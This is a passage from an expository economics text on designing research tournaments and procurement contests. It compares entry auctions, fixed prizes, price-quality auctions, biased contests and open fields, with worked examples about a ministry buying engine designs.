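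Giebe finds another case for admitting more contestants. He attributes Fullerton and McAfee's result to economies of scale. Once a sponsor has the best innovators, the next one adds a fixed cost and can only do the same research at a higher cost. In his own model, all firms pay the same amount for additional research but start with different abilities, and a firm's ability is equivalent to a number of free designs. He also interprets ability as the value of a different approach or a second opinion.

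Suppose that in the contest for ten designs, each firm's expertise is worth two free designs. Two firms would start with four designs and pay €6 million for the other six, plus €1 million in fixed costs. Four firms would start with eight and pay €2 million for the other two, plus €2 million in fixed costs. Admitting four firms instead of two would therefore cut the ministry's net cost from €7 million to €4 million, whereas without the free designs it would raise the cost from €11 million to €12 million. The right number depends on whether another firm brings something that the ministry couldn't get by paying the first two to work harder.

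### Finding the best two

Even if two is the right number, letting firms decide for themselves whether to enter doesn't guarantee that the sponsor gets the right two. Suppose fixed costs are a quarter of the prize and two firms have entered, each with a cost of €1.5 million per design, so that they just break even. A third firm that could develop designs for €1.2 million each would lose money if it joined them, even though it could make a profit if it replaced either one. Fullerton and McAfee show that, with two firms already in the contest, an outsider may find it unprofitable to join even if its costs are up to a third lower than the weaker entrant's.

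A fee that only the best firms are willing to pay would solve this, but the sponsor would have to know the firms' costs to set it. The ministry could instead hold a uniform-price auction, selling two places to the two highest bidders and charging both the third-highest bid. This works well for ordinary goods because the people who value them most bid the most, but the value of a place in a contest depends on who else gets in.

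McAfee (1998), in *Auctioning Capacity*, illustrates the difficulty with a "Birthdate Tournament". People bid to enter, and the two highest bidders each pay the third-highest bid. Of these two, the one whose birthday falls later in the year wins $10. Efficient selection would require people with later birthdays to bid more. But if they did, a small change in someone's bid would matter only when it tied with the highest losing bid. If that person got in, they would have the earlier birthday of the two entrants and lose, so they would do better to stay out. This reasoning leads everyone to bid zero, but then anyone with a late birthday would want to bid a little more. So no equilibrium exists in which later birthdays always mean higher bids.

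In a research tournament, too, each firm bids what a place would be worth if the firm turned out to be the weakest entrant, so the auction can select the best firms only if that value rises with ability. Ability raises the value because a more able firm does better against any given rival, but it also lowers the value because, if that firm is the weakest entrant, its rival must be even more able.

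When firms differ in research costs, either effect can be larger. Suppose costs are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and €2 million. A firm that turns out to be the weaker entrant then faces a rival whose cost is on average half its own, whether its own cost is €1 million or €2 million. Ignoring fixed costs, firms at both levels would bid about 11 percent of the prize, so the ministry couldn't use their bids to tell which is better. If costs instead range from €1 million to €2 million, the best firms can't face a much better rival. They bid about 25 percent of the prize and the worst bid about 18 percent, so the auction can identify the best firms.

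Fullerton and McAfee's general test uses H(c), the share of firms with costs below c, and its density h(c). The auction selects the lowest-cost firms if c × h(c)/H(c) falls as c rises. This ratio is the percentage increase in the share of firms with costs below c when c rises by 1 percent.

The auction always fails when firms differ in the quality of a design they already have. Suppose the prize is €10 million, a new design costs €1 million and its quality is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to €100 million. If the best design already in the contest is worth more than about €90 million, neither entrant will do any research, because a new design is too unlikely to beat it. A firm whose own design is that good would be certain to lose if it were the weaker entrant, so it bids nothing. The auction therefore cannot identify the strongest firms, which are the ones the ministry most wants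 to find.

Selecting the firm with the best existing design may also do little for research. In this example, when two firms enter and the better existing design is worth between about €70 million and €90 million, only the firm with the weaker design keeps searching.

A discriminatory-price auction, in which each winner pays its own bid, fails for a similar reason. Firms bid less than a place is worth to them, but their bids again rise with ability only if a more able firm would earn more as the weakest entrant than a less able firm would.

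*Four Issues in Auctions and Market Design* (McAfee 1999) applies the argument to radio spectrum, and it could also apply to AI licences. If a government auctions three licences in a market that can support only two firms, the weakest buyer will go out of business and lose what it paid. Licences then sometimes go to the wrong firms in every equilibrium of a standard auction.

### Making the losers pay

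Fullerton and McAfee's solution is an all-pay auction for entry. Every firm pays its bid whether or not it gets in, and the two highest bidders enter the contest. The sponsor also gives each entrant a small payment, called an interim prize. Fullerton and McAfee call the whole procedure a contestant-selection auction.

A firm in an all-pay auction pays its bid whether or not it wins a place, so it prefers a place with any chance of profit to none. In a uniform-price auction, it pays only if it wins, so it may regret winning. To outbid a slightly less able rival in the all-pay auction, a firm will raise its bid by an amount that depends on what the place would be worth to it as the weakest entrant. These increases add up from the least able firm to the most able, so bids rise with ability as long as each increase is positive, even if the increases get smaller. The interim prize ensures that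 they are positive when the weakest entrant has no chance of winning the contest.

McAfee's birthday game shows how this works. Suppose three people compete for two places, every birthday is equally likely and each entrant gets an interim prize of $1. In equilibrium, each person's bid in dollars equals their chance of getting in. Someone born in the middle of the year gets in unless both rivals have later birthdays, so they bid 75 cents. Someone born on 31 December bids almost $1. The average bid is about 67 cents, so the sponsor collects an average of $2 from the three bidders, the same amount it pays out in interim prizes.

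Fullerton and McAfee prove that the interim prize costs the sponsor nothing in research contests too, because firms raise their bids by just enough to cover it, whatever its size. They also show that, in theory, the all-pay auction costs the sponsor the same on average as a uniform-price auction in cases where the uniform-price auction works.

Firms may object to paying for a place they don't get. McAfee lists "payment without permit" as a political drawback of the all-pay auction, and wrote in 1999 that he knew of no case where one had been used. Charging for entry can also backfire if the sponsor can't refuse to deal with firms that bypass the contest. Ding and Wolfstetter point out that such a sponsor has to persuade innovators both to pay for registration and to submit their work, which can require a more generous contest than one with free registration.

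Fullerton and McAfee's auction may not always be necessary. In Giebe's model, firms reveal their ability in a standard auction, because each firm's expected profit depends on its own ability and not on who else enters. A head start in that model consists of free attempts with unknown results, whereas in Fullerton and McAfee's case it is a finished design that a rival may already have beaten.

Giebe also suggests that ordinary shortlisting resembles an entry auction. Firms that want a place must write a detailed proposal or build a prototype, and the buyer picks those that seem most able. The cost of this work serves as the bid, and the losers bear it too. But the ministry doesn't receive that money, so it bears the full cost of the prize. In the example with costs of €1 million, €1.2 million and €1.4 million, it would then pay €2.2 million for a contest between the best two firms and €1.8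 million for one among all three.

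## Che and Gale's case for two bidders who name their own prize

Without entry fees, Fullerton and McAfee's argument for two firms is much weaker, because a larger field needs a smaller prize. Che and Gale also recommend two firms, but for a buyer who can't collect money in advance. In their model, each firm names the price it wants for its innovation. Research involves no luck, so if two firms are equally efficient, the one that spends more always gets the better result.

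### Offers of quality and price

Suppose the defence ministry invites several firms to develop an engine. Each pays for its own research and then offers its engine at a price. The ministry buys the engine with the largest surplus, which is its value minus its price. If one firm offers an engine worth €80 million for €45 million and another offers one worth €60 million for €20 million, the ministry takes the second, because its surplus is €40 million rather than €35 million. As with a fixed prize, no court has to judge the engines.

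Earlier work on research contests took the form of the contest as given, whereas Che and Gale looked for the best form. In the class of contests they considered, as Letina and Schmutzler describe it in *Inducing Variety*, the buyer announces a set of allowable prices, each firm picks one after doing its research, and the buyer pays the price picked by the firm it buys from. The contest is a fixed-prize tournament if the set contains a single price and an auction if it contains every price from zero upward. The buyer could also set a maximum price or allow only two prices. Che and Gale find that when firms have the same technology, no contest in this class is better for the buyer than an auction between two of them.

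The result assumes that firms know each other's costs. It also requires that the first small improvement in quality cost almost nothing, as Kovenock and Lu (2020) point out in *All Pay Quality-Bids in Score Procurement Auctions*.

### Why a third rival lowers the best effort

The effect of a third firm is easiest to see with a fixed prize. Suppose the firm that spends the most on research wins €20 million, and each euro of spending improves the engine by the same amount. This is an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get their money back.

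If a firm knew that its rival would spend €12 million, it could spend slightly more and take the prize. In equilibrium, firms therefore choose their spending at random. With two firms, each is equally likely to spend any amount from zero to €20 million. A firm that spends €12 million has a 60 percent chance of winning €20 million, so it breaks even on average, as it would with any other amount in that range.

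Now suppose n equal firms compete for a prize P. Let F(x) be the probability that a given rival spends less than x. A firm that spends x wins if all n − 1 rivals spend less, and it must break even:

P × F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ = x, so F(x) = (x/P)^(1/(n−1)).

This distribution has an average of P/n. Total effort is therefore P on average, however many firms compete. The probability that every firm spends less than x is F(x)ⁿ, or (x/P)^(n/(n−1)), which gives an average for the highest effort of

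Pn/(2n − 1).

With a prize of €20 million, the best effort averages €13.3 million with two firms, €12 million with three and €11.4 million with four, and it approaches €10 million as the field grows. The firms' total spending averages €20 million in every case, but the losers' share rises from €6.7 million with two firms to €8 million with three. This extra spending by losers adds nothing to the engine the ministry buys, whereas in Taylor's model some of the extra work would have been useful because any of the firms might have found the best design by luck.

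But three equal firms don't have to behave in the same way. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, show that this contest has infinitely many other equilibria. In one of them, the third firm never spends anything and the other two behave as if it weren't there. In others, it spends either nothing or more than some minimum. Total effort still averages €20 million in all of them, and the best effort averages between €12 million and €13.3 million. A third firm therefore never raises the average best effort, though it doesn't lower it if it stays out.

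### The auction, step by step

In Che and Gale's auction, firms choose a price as well as a quality. Let x be the value of an engine in units of €100 million, and suppose it costs x²/2 to develop, in the same units. An engine worth €50 million then costs €12.5 million, and one worth €100 million costs €50 million. If the ministry could do the research itself at this cost, it would stop at €100 million, because beyond that point each extra euro of value would cost more than a euro to develop. It would keep €50 million, the largest surplus the project can produce.

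Consider a firm whose offer would leave the ministry a surplus of s. Its price is x − s. If G(s) is the probability that such an offer wins, the firm's expected profit is

G(s)(x − s) − x²/2.

The firm can improve its engine and raise its price by the same amount without changing the ministry's surplus. It receives the higher price with probability G(s), while the improvement costs x per unit. It therefore chooses x = G(s), which makes its expected profit

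G(s)²/2 − G(s)s.

With equal firms, this profit must be zero. A firm that chooses its offer at random must expect the same profit from every offer it makes, and the lowest offer is certain to lose and so earns nothing. Setting the expression to zero gives G(s) = 2s, so x = 2s and the price, x − s, is half the engine's value.

An offer must beat n − 1 others to win, so the probability that a single firm offers less than s is (2s)^(1/(n−1)). This is the same distribution as before, with one half in place of P. The best surplus therefore averages n/(4n − 2), which is 1/3 with two firms and 0.30 with three.

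Suppose the ministry offers a fixed prize P instead. Firms break even when F(x)ⁿ⁻¹P = x²/2, and the best quality averages k√(2P), where k = 2n/(3n − 1). After paying the prize, the ministry keeps k√(2P) − P on average. The best prize for the ministry satisfies √(2P) = k and leaves it k²/2, which is 0.32 with two firms (k = 0.80) and 0.28 with three (k = 0.75).

| Firms | Ministry keeps with an auction (€ million) | Ministry keeps with the best fixed prize (€ million) |
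|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 32.0 |
| 3 | 30.0 | 28.1 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 26.4 |
| 10 | 26.3 | 23.8 |

The number of firms matters more here than the choice between an auction and a fixed prize. A ministry does better by offering two firms a fixed prize than by holding an auction among three.

The auction does better because a firm invests until the cost of adding another euro of value to its engine equals the chance that the ministry will use the engine. Under a fixed prize, a better engine earns a firm more only by raising its chance of winning. With two firms, one that is almost certain to win develops an engine worth €100 million in the auction, but only €80 million under the best fixed prize. A firm with an even chance develops one worth €50 million in the auction and €57 million under the fixed prize. The fixed prize therefore leads firms to invest too much in engines that will probably lose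 and too little in those that will probably win.

A buyer who could make the reward depend on quality would do no better than with the auction. According to *The optimal design of rewards in contests*, the best reward for equal contestants is the cost of the innovation divided by its marginal cost. In the engine example this is x²/2 divided by x, or half the value of the engine, which is also what firms ask for in the auction.

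The ministry also gets the same average surplus if the firms see each other's engines before naming their prices. The firm with the better engine then charges the difference in quality, and its rival can't win even with a price of zero. The ministry's surplus therefore equals the value of the second-best engine, which averages €33.3 million with two firms and €30 million with three. Kovenock and Lu prove that, for two suppliers who don't know each other's costs, it makes no difference on average whether they name their prices before or after seeing each other's work. They also find that refunding the loser's research costs tends to improve quality but leave the buyer worse off.

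### Why not one firm

A single firm would waste no research. If it could name its price, it would develop an engine worth €100 million, ask €100 million for it and make a profit of €50 million, so the ministry would gain nothing. If the ministry could charge a €50 million fee in advance, it would recover the whole profit and would not need a second firm. Che and Gale include a second firm because their buyer can't charge such a fee.

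The second firm would also be unnecessary if a court could verify quality. The ministry could then order an engine worth €100 million, pay €50 million on delivery and refuse anything worse. In *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design*, Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2024) study buyers who can write such contracts but don't know which firm has the lowest costs, when each firm has to invest before it knows whether it will win. They find, under a mild assumption, that a buyer who limits entry and then treats the entrants equally should admit either one firm or all of them. One is best when the firms' costs differ little, because a second investment would mostly duplicate the first, while admitting all of them is best when finding the cheapest firm matters more. So when more than two firms are available, the case for exactly two depends on quality being impossible to verify.

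### Handicapping the better firm

When firms have different costs, Che and Gale advise the buyer to invite the two most efficient and handicap the better one. Suppose the better firm has the costs used above and the second firm's costs are 25 percent higher. The second firm can offer the ministry a surplus of at most €40 million without losing money, by developing an engine worth €80 million for €40 million and selling it at cost. The better firm can match that surplus and still earn €10 million, by developing an engine worth €100 million for €50 million and selling it for €60 million.

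The second firm determines how much the better firm has to offer, so the buyer wants the second most efficient firm. If the ministry instead invited a firm with costs 50 percent above the leader's, the leader would have to offer a surplus of only €33 million. Inviting the third firm as well would change nothing in this example, because it can't match the other two. If several weaker firms were equally good, adding another could do harm. Baye and colleagues show that, in a fixed-prize contest between one strong bidder and several equal weaker ones, total spending is highest when only one of the weaker bidders competes. They also warn against assuming that only one will compete, since there are equilibria in which any number of them do.

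The buyer can handicap a firm by restricting the prices it may ask. Protopappas and Rietzke describe a version of Che and Gale's contest in which each supplier has its own list of allowable prices. In the engine example, the ministry's best ceiling on the better firm's price is about €15.3 million. At that price, the firm can offer an engine worth at most €55.3 million without losing money. This leaves the ministry €40 million, the same as the rival firm's best offer.

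| | No ceiling | Ceiling of €15.3 million on the better firm |
|---|---|---|
| Better firm's chance of winning | 70% | 44% |
| Average value of the engine bought (€ million) | 68 | 50 |
| Average price paid (€ million) | 44 | 22 |
| Average surplus kept by the ministry (€ million) | 24 | 28 |
| Better firm's average profit (€ million) | 10 | 0 |

The ministry gains €4 million from the ceiling, but it gets a much worse engine. The better firm loses €10 million, so the ministry and the two firms together are €6 million worse off. A government that cared about the firms' profits as well as its own budget, or that needed the best engine, should not impose this handicap. The ministry also has to know both firms' costs to set the ceiling. If it regularly handicaps whichever firm is more efficient, firms will have less reason to become efficient.

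Handicapping is less drastic than excluding the strongest bidder altogether, which can also raise total spending in some contests.

### Biased contests with more than two firms

With two firms, favouring one is the same as handicapping the other. With three or more, the designer can also choose whom to favour among the rest, and a large enough handicap makes a firm drop out. Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, study this problem in lottery-form contests, where the firm that does the most research doesn't always win. The designer can count some firms' research for more than others' or give some firms a head start. A designer who can weight research in this way gains nothing from also giving head starts.

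Their method is to choose each firm's chance of winning directly and then find the biases that produce it. Suppose a firm has a chance p of winning the prize P, and its research costs c per design. Its chance of winning rises at the rate p(1 − p)/z when it does z designs, whatever the bias. It therefore stops when P × p(1 − p)/z = c, so that

z = p(1 − p)P/c.

With a prize of €20 million and costs of €1 million per design, two firms with even chances develop five designs each. Suppose a third firm has costs of €2 million per design, and the contest designer sets the rules so that this firm wins 10 percent of the time and the others 45 percent each. The first two firms now develop 4.95 designs each, and the third develops 0.9. Adding the less efficient firm raises the total from 10 designs to 10.8.

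This works because p(1 − p) hardly changes when p is close to one half. The designer can shift a small chance of winning from the two leaders to a third firm with little effect on the leaders' research, and the third firm, which would otherwise do nothing, starts to compete. Fu and Wu conclude that a designer who wants the most total effort should keep at least three firms active whenever possible and give each of them less than an even chance of winning.

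Fu and Wu show that a designer who cares only about the winner's effort should instead keep only the two strongest contestants active. In the example, the winner develops five designs on average when two firms compete, but only about 4.5 when the third takes part. This result agrees with Che and Gale, in whose model an innovation's quality depends only on the research of the firm that made it. But total effort matters in Fullerton and McAfee's model, so a sponsor who could bias the contest but couldn't charge fees would want at least three active firms for a given prize.

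Fu and Wu also reject the general advice to make contests more even. With more than two contestants, the best rules can make the strongest the least likely to win, or give the most help to someone in the middle. *Innovation Contests* (Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2014) cites a 2012 study, by Fu and two colleagues, in which a sponsor divides a fixed budget between a prize and research subsidies. Even with only two firms, the sponsor should favour the weaker one if research effort is very effective and the stronger one if it is not.

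### When luck matters

Experiments give some support to letting firms name their prices. In *Using Auctions To Reward Tournament Winners*, Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (2002) added a first-price auction to the end of a research tournament, so that contestants competed on both quality and price. In their laboratory experiments, the sponsor generally paid less than with a fixed prize. They thought the saving could be important for the US Department of Defense.

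A lower price doesn't by itself make the sponsor better off, because the innovation may also be worse. In the engine example, the two-firm auction costs the ministry €33.3 million on average. A fixed prize that produced an equally good engine on average would cost €34.7 million, so the auction saves only about 4 percent.

When design quality depends on luck, the buyer can do better with a fixed prize than by letting the firms name their own. In the earlier example, where two firms each spend €10 million on one design of random quality, a fixed prize of €20 million leaves the ministry €47 million on average. If the firms instead see both designs and then name their prices, the winner charges for its lead, which averages €33 million. The ministry then keeps an average of €33 million, and the firms make an average joint profit of €13 million because one of them happened to draw a much better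 design. *Fixed-prize tournaments versus first-price auctions in innovation contests* (2005) reaches the same conclusion for two identical firms whose research is subject to large random factors. An auction can leave them higher rents, so a buyer who can't charge for entry may prefer a fixed prize.

The auction can also lose its advantage when nobody knows which approach to a problem will work. In Letina and Schmutzler's model, all approaches cost the same and two firms choose among them before learning which is best. A fixed prize leads both firms to choose the same approach. An auction leads them to vary their approaches by the most efficient amount, but gives them more profit than necessary. The buyer does best by allowing only two prices, a low one and a high one. A firm can then win at the high price only if its innovation is sufficiently better than its rival's, which gives it a reason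 to try a different approach.

Protopappas and Rietzke find that a fixed prize works better when the firms already specialise in different approaches. If neither firm has an advantage and their specialisations are different enough, a fixed prize with suitable fees or subsidies produces the efficient variety. An auction does so in a wider range of cases, but the buyer may still prefer a fixed prize if it must offer both firms the same terms.

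Uncertainty about the right approach also weakens the case for admitting only two firms. Letina and Schmutzler note that a buyer may benefit from inviting many suppliers, because each might try the approach that turns out to be best.

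## The case for an open field

The case for a large field is older than the theory of research tournaments. In the 1950s Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, studied how the US Air Force should develop weapons when nobody knew which design would work. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he modeled a policy of running several projects side by side while they are still cheap and choosing among them later. The policy looked best when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance and was unsure how to get it, and when prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

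### Parallel research

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and flight tests then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of development, and a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. Each prototype has a 40 percent chance of being good, and the Air Force finishes developing only one design.

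| Prototypes built at once | Chance that at least one is good | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90 | 58 | 148 |
| 2 | 64% | 88 | 51 | 139 |
| 3 | 78% | 91 | 46 | 137 |
| 4 | 87% | 96 | 44 | 140 |

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because it makes the Air Force less likely to end up with a poor design. The third is worth building only if the Air Force is in a hurry.

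Scherer objects that Nelson left out a cheaper plan, in which the Air Force builds one prototype, tests it, and builds another only if the first is poor. If it tries up to three in turn, the expected cost falls to $80 million, but the aircraft takes almost 66 months. Building two at once is better only if a month's delay costs more than about $0.5 million. In Scherer's own calculations, where each approach has a 1 percent chance of success, spreading the attempts over two periods is much more profitable than making them all at once, but a third or fourth period adds little.

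Parallel research also protects a sponsor from choosing the wrong approach at the start. Scherer's example is the atomic bomb. The US government initially supported five ways of producing fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million. In December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. The centrifuge proved intractable, and the government cancelled its production plant within a year. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from gaseous diffusion combined with electromagnetic separation, which the government would not have had if it had kept only the two favourites.

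In Nelson's example, the Air Force pays for every prototype, so adding a third doesn't reduce the effort put into the first two. Contestants who pay for their own research might well work less hard when another contestant enters. Nelson's argument explains why extra attempts are valuable, but a contest designer also has to weigh that value against any effort they discourage.

### More variety, less effort

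Terwiesch and Xu try to weigh the two effects against each other. They had in mind companies such as InnoCentive, which posted its clients' scientific problems to 95,000 registered solvers and typically offered between $10,000 and $50,000 for a solution. In their model, the quality of an entry is the sum of the contestant's expertise, the return on its effort and luck. They study three kinds of project, in each of which something different matters most:

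- In an expertise-based project, such as adapting a known manufacturing process to a new factory, there is no luck, but some contestants know more than others.
- In an ideation project, such as designing a logo, contestants are equally able, and luck is whether the sponsor happens to like the result.
- In a trial-and-error project, contestants run experiments whose results they can't predict, and submit the best.

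An ideation project shows the trade-off most clearly. Suppose all the engine makers are equally able, and none knows what the ministry will like. If a firm spends e on research, its engine is worth θ ln(e) plus luck, where θ measures how much research improves an engine. As in Terwiesch and Xu, luck follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail. The best of n equally good efforts then beats the average by μ ln(n), where μ measures how widely luck varies.

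With this kind of luck, a firm's chance of winning is proportional to e raised to the power θ/μ. For n firms and a prize P, equilibrium effort is then

e = (θ/μ) × P(n − 1)/n²,

and the best engine is worth θ ln(e) + μ ln(n) on average, plus a constant. The first term falls as the field grows beyond two, and the second rises.

Let θ be €10 million and μ be €15 million. Doubling every firm's research then adds about €7 million to the value of the best engine, and doubling the number of firms adds about €10 million if each does as much research as before. With a prize of €20 million, two firms spend €3.3 million each and ten firms spend €1.2 million each. Going from two firms to ten therefore lowers the best engine's value by about €10 million because each firm does less research, but raises it by about €24 million because there is more variety. The ministry gets an engine worth about €14 million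 more for the same prize.

The comparison is closer if the ministry can charge entry fees, because it then recovers the rents and in effect pays for the research. Its best prize makes total research spending equal to θ (€10 million), whatever the number of firms. The amount it keeps then varies with the number of firms, n, as (μ − θ) ln(n), so more firms are better if μ is larger than θ and fewer are better if it is smaller.

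Fullerton and McAfee's model is the case where μ and θ are equal. Only the total number of designs matters, so even a small fixed cost of taking part makes two the best number of firms. But if μ is €15 million and θ is €10 million, and each firm pays the same €0.5 million to take part as in the earlier example, the best number is ten.

Admitting another firm is therefore worth more when firms think differently from one another and when each soon runs out of good ideas. Terwiesch and Xu add that the sponsor must be able to describe the problem clearly to outsiders, which rules out complex projects whose parts depend on each other in ways nobody has yet specified.

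They also suggest paying the winner according to the quality of its entry, which would restore some of the lost effort. This is less useful to a sponsor who chose a contest because courts cannot verify quality.

### A mistake about effort

In *Innovation and Crowdsourcing Contests*, Körpeoğlu (2015) showed that not every contestant in an expertise-based project works less hard as the field grows. More rivals lower a contestant's chance of winning, but they also raise the expected quality of the runner-up, which a contestant has to beat. Terwiesch and Xu thought that every contestant would work less hard because they overlooked the second effect.

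Suppose each firm's expertise makes its engine worth between zero and €10 million before any research, with every value equally likely. Each firm knows only its own expertise. Every euro spent on research adds exactly one euro to the engine's value, and the prize is €20 million.

| Firms | Research by a firm with the most expertise possible (€ million) | Research by a firm with average expertise (€ million) | Average value of the best engine (€ million) |
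|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 1.3 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

A firm with average expertise has little hope of beating nine rivals, so it submits the engine it already has. A firm with the most expertise does more research, because the best of nine rivals is likely to be nearly as good as it is. The best engine barely changes when a third firm joins, but it is clearly better when ten compete. Some of that gain comes from research, and some from the greater chance that the contest includes a very able firm.

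*Management Science*, which had published the original paper, later published the correction as *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*. The correction concludes that an open contest is more likely to be best than Terwiesch and Xu had thought, so their mistake had led them to understate their case. Taylor's mistake, described earlier, was similar.

Körpeoğlu also studies contests in which the sponsor uses more than one entry. With a single prize and many common distributions of luck, open entry is best if luck varies widely enough or if the sponsor uses enough of the entries. Two excellent geologists might have found the best drilling target at Red Lake, a mine owned by the Canadian company Goldcorp, but the company could profit from dozens of targets. In 2000 it published the mine's geological data and offered $575,000 for the best proposals on where to drill. More than 1,400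 people from 51 countries took part, and they identified or helped to confirm 110 targets, more than 80 percent of which yielded significant gold.

### How luck changes effort

Even among equally able firms, a larger field doesn't always reduce effort. List, Van Soest and colleagues (2014), in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, find that effort rises with the number of contestants if good draws are common and falls if they are rare. They tested this theory in a laboratory experiment and a field experiment, and report that it had "a fair amount of explanatory power" in both.

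Ryvkin and Drugov (2019), in *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments*, explain why. In their model, a firm's output is its effort plus luck, and the highest output wins. When all firms make the same effort, a little more effort changes the result only if the firm would otherwise have lost narrowly to its luckiest rival. Its value therefore depends on how likely the firm's own luck is to land close to that rival's. If f is the density of luck and the prize is one, firms increase their effort until

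marginal cost of effort = average of f at the luck of the luckiest rival.

With more rivals, the luckiest of them tends to be luckier. If luck that good is common, a close finish becomes more likely and every firm works harder, but if it is rare, the opposite happens.

Suppose luck adds between zero and €100 million to an engine's value. The table shows how much a firm improves its chance of winning by making its engine worth €1 million more.

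| Luck | 2 firms | 3 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good draws more common than bad ones | 1.3 points | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |
| All draws equally common | 1.0 points | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| Good draws less common than bad ones | 1.3 points | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |

(The density rises linearly from zero in the first row and falls linearly to zero in the last.) When all draws are equally likely, each firm's effort doesn't depend on the number of rivals, so ten firms together do five times as much research as two, provided the prize is large enough for all ten to take part.

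Total effort can also fall as firms join if luck has a heavy upper tail (extreme values are rare but not very rare) and the cost of effort doesn't rise too steeply. In one of Ryvkin and Drugov's examples, k contestants make a total effort of 2/(k + 1), so two contestants produce 0.67 and ten produce only 0.18. They conclude that a designer who wants the most total effort should restrict entry when luck has this kind of tail.

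A sponsor who wants the best output should often admit more contestants. In the same example, the contest's best output has a median of about 2.7 with two contestants and 13.9 with ten. With ten, effort almost disappears, but it contributed little to begin with, and ten draws from a heavy-tailed distribution are much more likely than two to include an exceptional one. Heavy tails are therefore a good reason either to limit entry or to open it, depending on what the designer wants, even when the contestants are the same.

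### Depth and breadth of search

Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that two firms are best when there is no deadline, however heavy the tail, because firms can make up for a small field by searching longer. They also prove that a larger field is better if each firm has a limited number of attempts and the tail is heavy enough.

Two kinds of engine research illustrate both results. In the first, as before, a design is equally likely to be worth anything from zero to €100 million. In the second, values follow a Pareto distribution, the standard example of a heavy tail. Every design is worth at least €10 million, and the chance of exceeding any higher value falls by 58 percent each time that value doubles. In both cases, the average design is worth €50 million and each design costs €1 million. The table shows the average value of the best engine in millions of euros.

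| | 2 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on designs, thin tail | 97 | 95 |
| No limit on designs, heavy tail | 526 | 508 |
| Two designs per firm, thin tail | 80 | 95 |
| Two designs per firm, heavy tail | 142 | 506 |

In the first two rows, the prize is €20 million, and the firms again spend all of it on research. With two firms, each keeps searching until it finds a design in the top 10 percent. With ten, each stops once it has one in the top half. Both groups develop the same number of designs on average, but the ten firms can all stop with ordinary ones. Longer searches by fewer firms are therefore a better use of the money, even when exceptional designs are extremely valuable.

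In the last two rows, every firm uses both its attempts, as it will if the prize is large enough. Two firms can then develop only four designs, however large the prize. Ten firms develop 20 and together spend €16 million more. With a thin tail, the extra designs raise the value of the best engine by about €15 million, roughly what they cost. With a heavy tail, they raise it by €364 million.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that for any field size there is some Pareto tail heavy enough to make a larger field better. The required tail gets heavier as firms are allowed more attempts, and with unlimited attempts no tail is heavy enough. They suggest Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that funded dozens of Covid-19 vaccine candidates in parallel, as an example of breadth under time pressure. They suggest basic research such as CRISPR gene editing, which tends to come from small groups with many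 years to work, as an example of depth. These examples only illustrate the theory, which nobody has yet tested on procurement data.

The advantage of ten firms therefore depends on how heavy the tails of real research are. Scherer reports that in samples of innovations that reached the market, the most profitable tenth earned between 48 and 93 percent of all profits. The best tenth of designs account for 63 percent of total value in the heavy-tailed example, which is within that range, but would account for only 19 percent with a thin tail. However, Scherer also finds that profits usually fit a log-normal distribution, whose extreme tail is thinner than a Pareto distribution's. The table may therefore exaggerate the advantage of ten firms, though correcting for this probably wouldn't reverse it.

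The designer can also choose the deadline, and could give two firms more time instead of admitting eight more. This is Scherer's objection to Nelson, and the answer again depends on how harmful delay would be. A ministry in peacetime can probably wait for two firms to search thoroughly. During a pandemic or a war, it may have to admit more firms because it can't wait that long.

### Evidence from software contests

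The best evidence on field size comes from contests with a very short deadline. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) studies 2,775 contestants in 755 contests on TopCoder, a competitive programming platform. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder randomly assigned them to rooms of at most 20, and room size depended largely on how many people were left over when TopCoder divided up the total. Field size was therefore close to random, which is rare in data on real contests.

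In larger rooms, most contestants scored lower but the most skilled scored higher, much as in the example illustrating Körpeoğlu's argument. Boudreau and colleagues then fitted a model of the contest to the data and used it to simulate rooms of different sizes. In the simulations, going from 14 contestants to 25 lowered the average score by 41 points and raised the top score by 386. For comparison, the average score in the data was 271.

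Larger rooms also save money, because TopCoder pays prizes in each room and would need fewer rooms. If it used the savings to increase each room's prizes in proportion to room size, the same change would raise the average score by 113 points and the top score by 1,096. A sponsor who holds the prize fixed when comparing fields of different sizes may therefore underestimate the benefit of the larger one, at least if the alternative is several small contests at once.

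The simulation extrapolates from data that cover only rooms of 15 to 20 people. It can't show whether two contestants would do better than 14, so it doesn't directly test the advice to admit two. The stakes were also low, with prizes averaging $110. The model fits best if contestants also valued places as low as tenth, which an engine maker would probably value less.

Boudreau and colleagues see little downside to TopCoder's policy of letting anyone join, but the platform limits each competition room to 20 people and admits only programmers above a certain skill rating to the stronger of its two divisions. Weak newcomers therefore can't crowd out or discourage the best programmers. TopCoder's example supports letting everyone apply to a platform that runs many limited contests more strongly than it supports letting anyone enter a single contest, such as Netflix's.

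### Rivalry over designs and in other markets

Firms choose what kind of design to develop, though most of these models treat variety as a matter of chance. Ganuza and Hauk (2002), in *Allocating Ideas*, study two firms that each choose between a conservative design and a radical one. The sponsor learns which it prefers only after seeing the designs. They argue that the two firms with the lowest costs may therefore be the wrong pair to admit.

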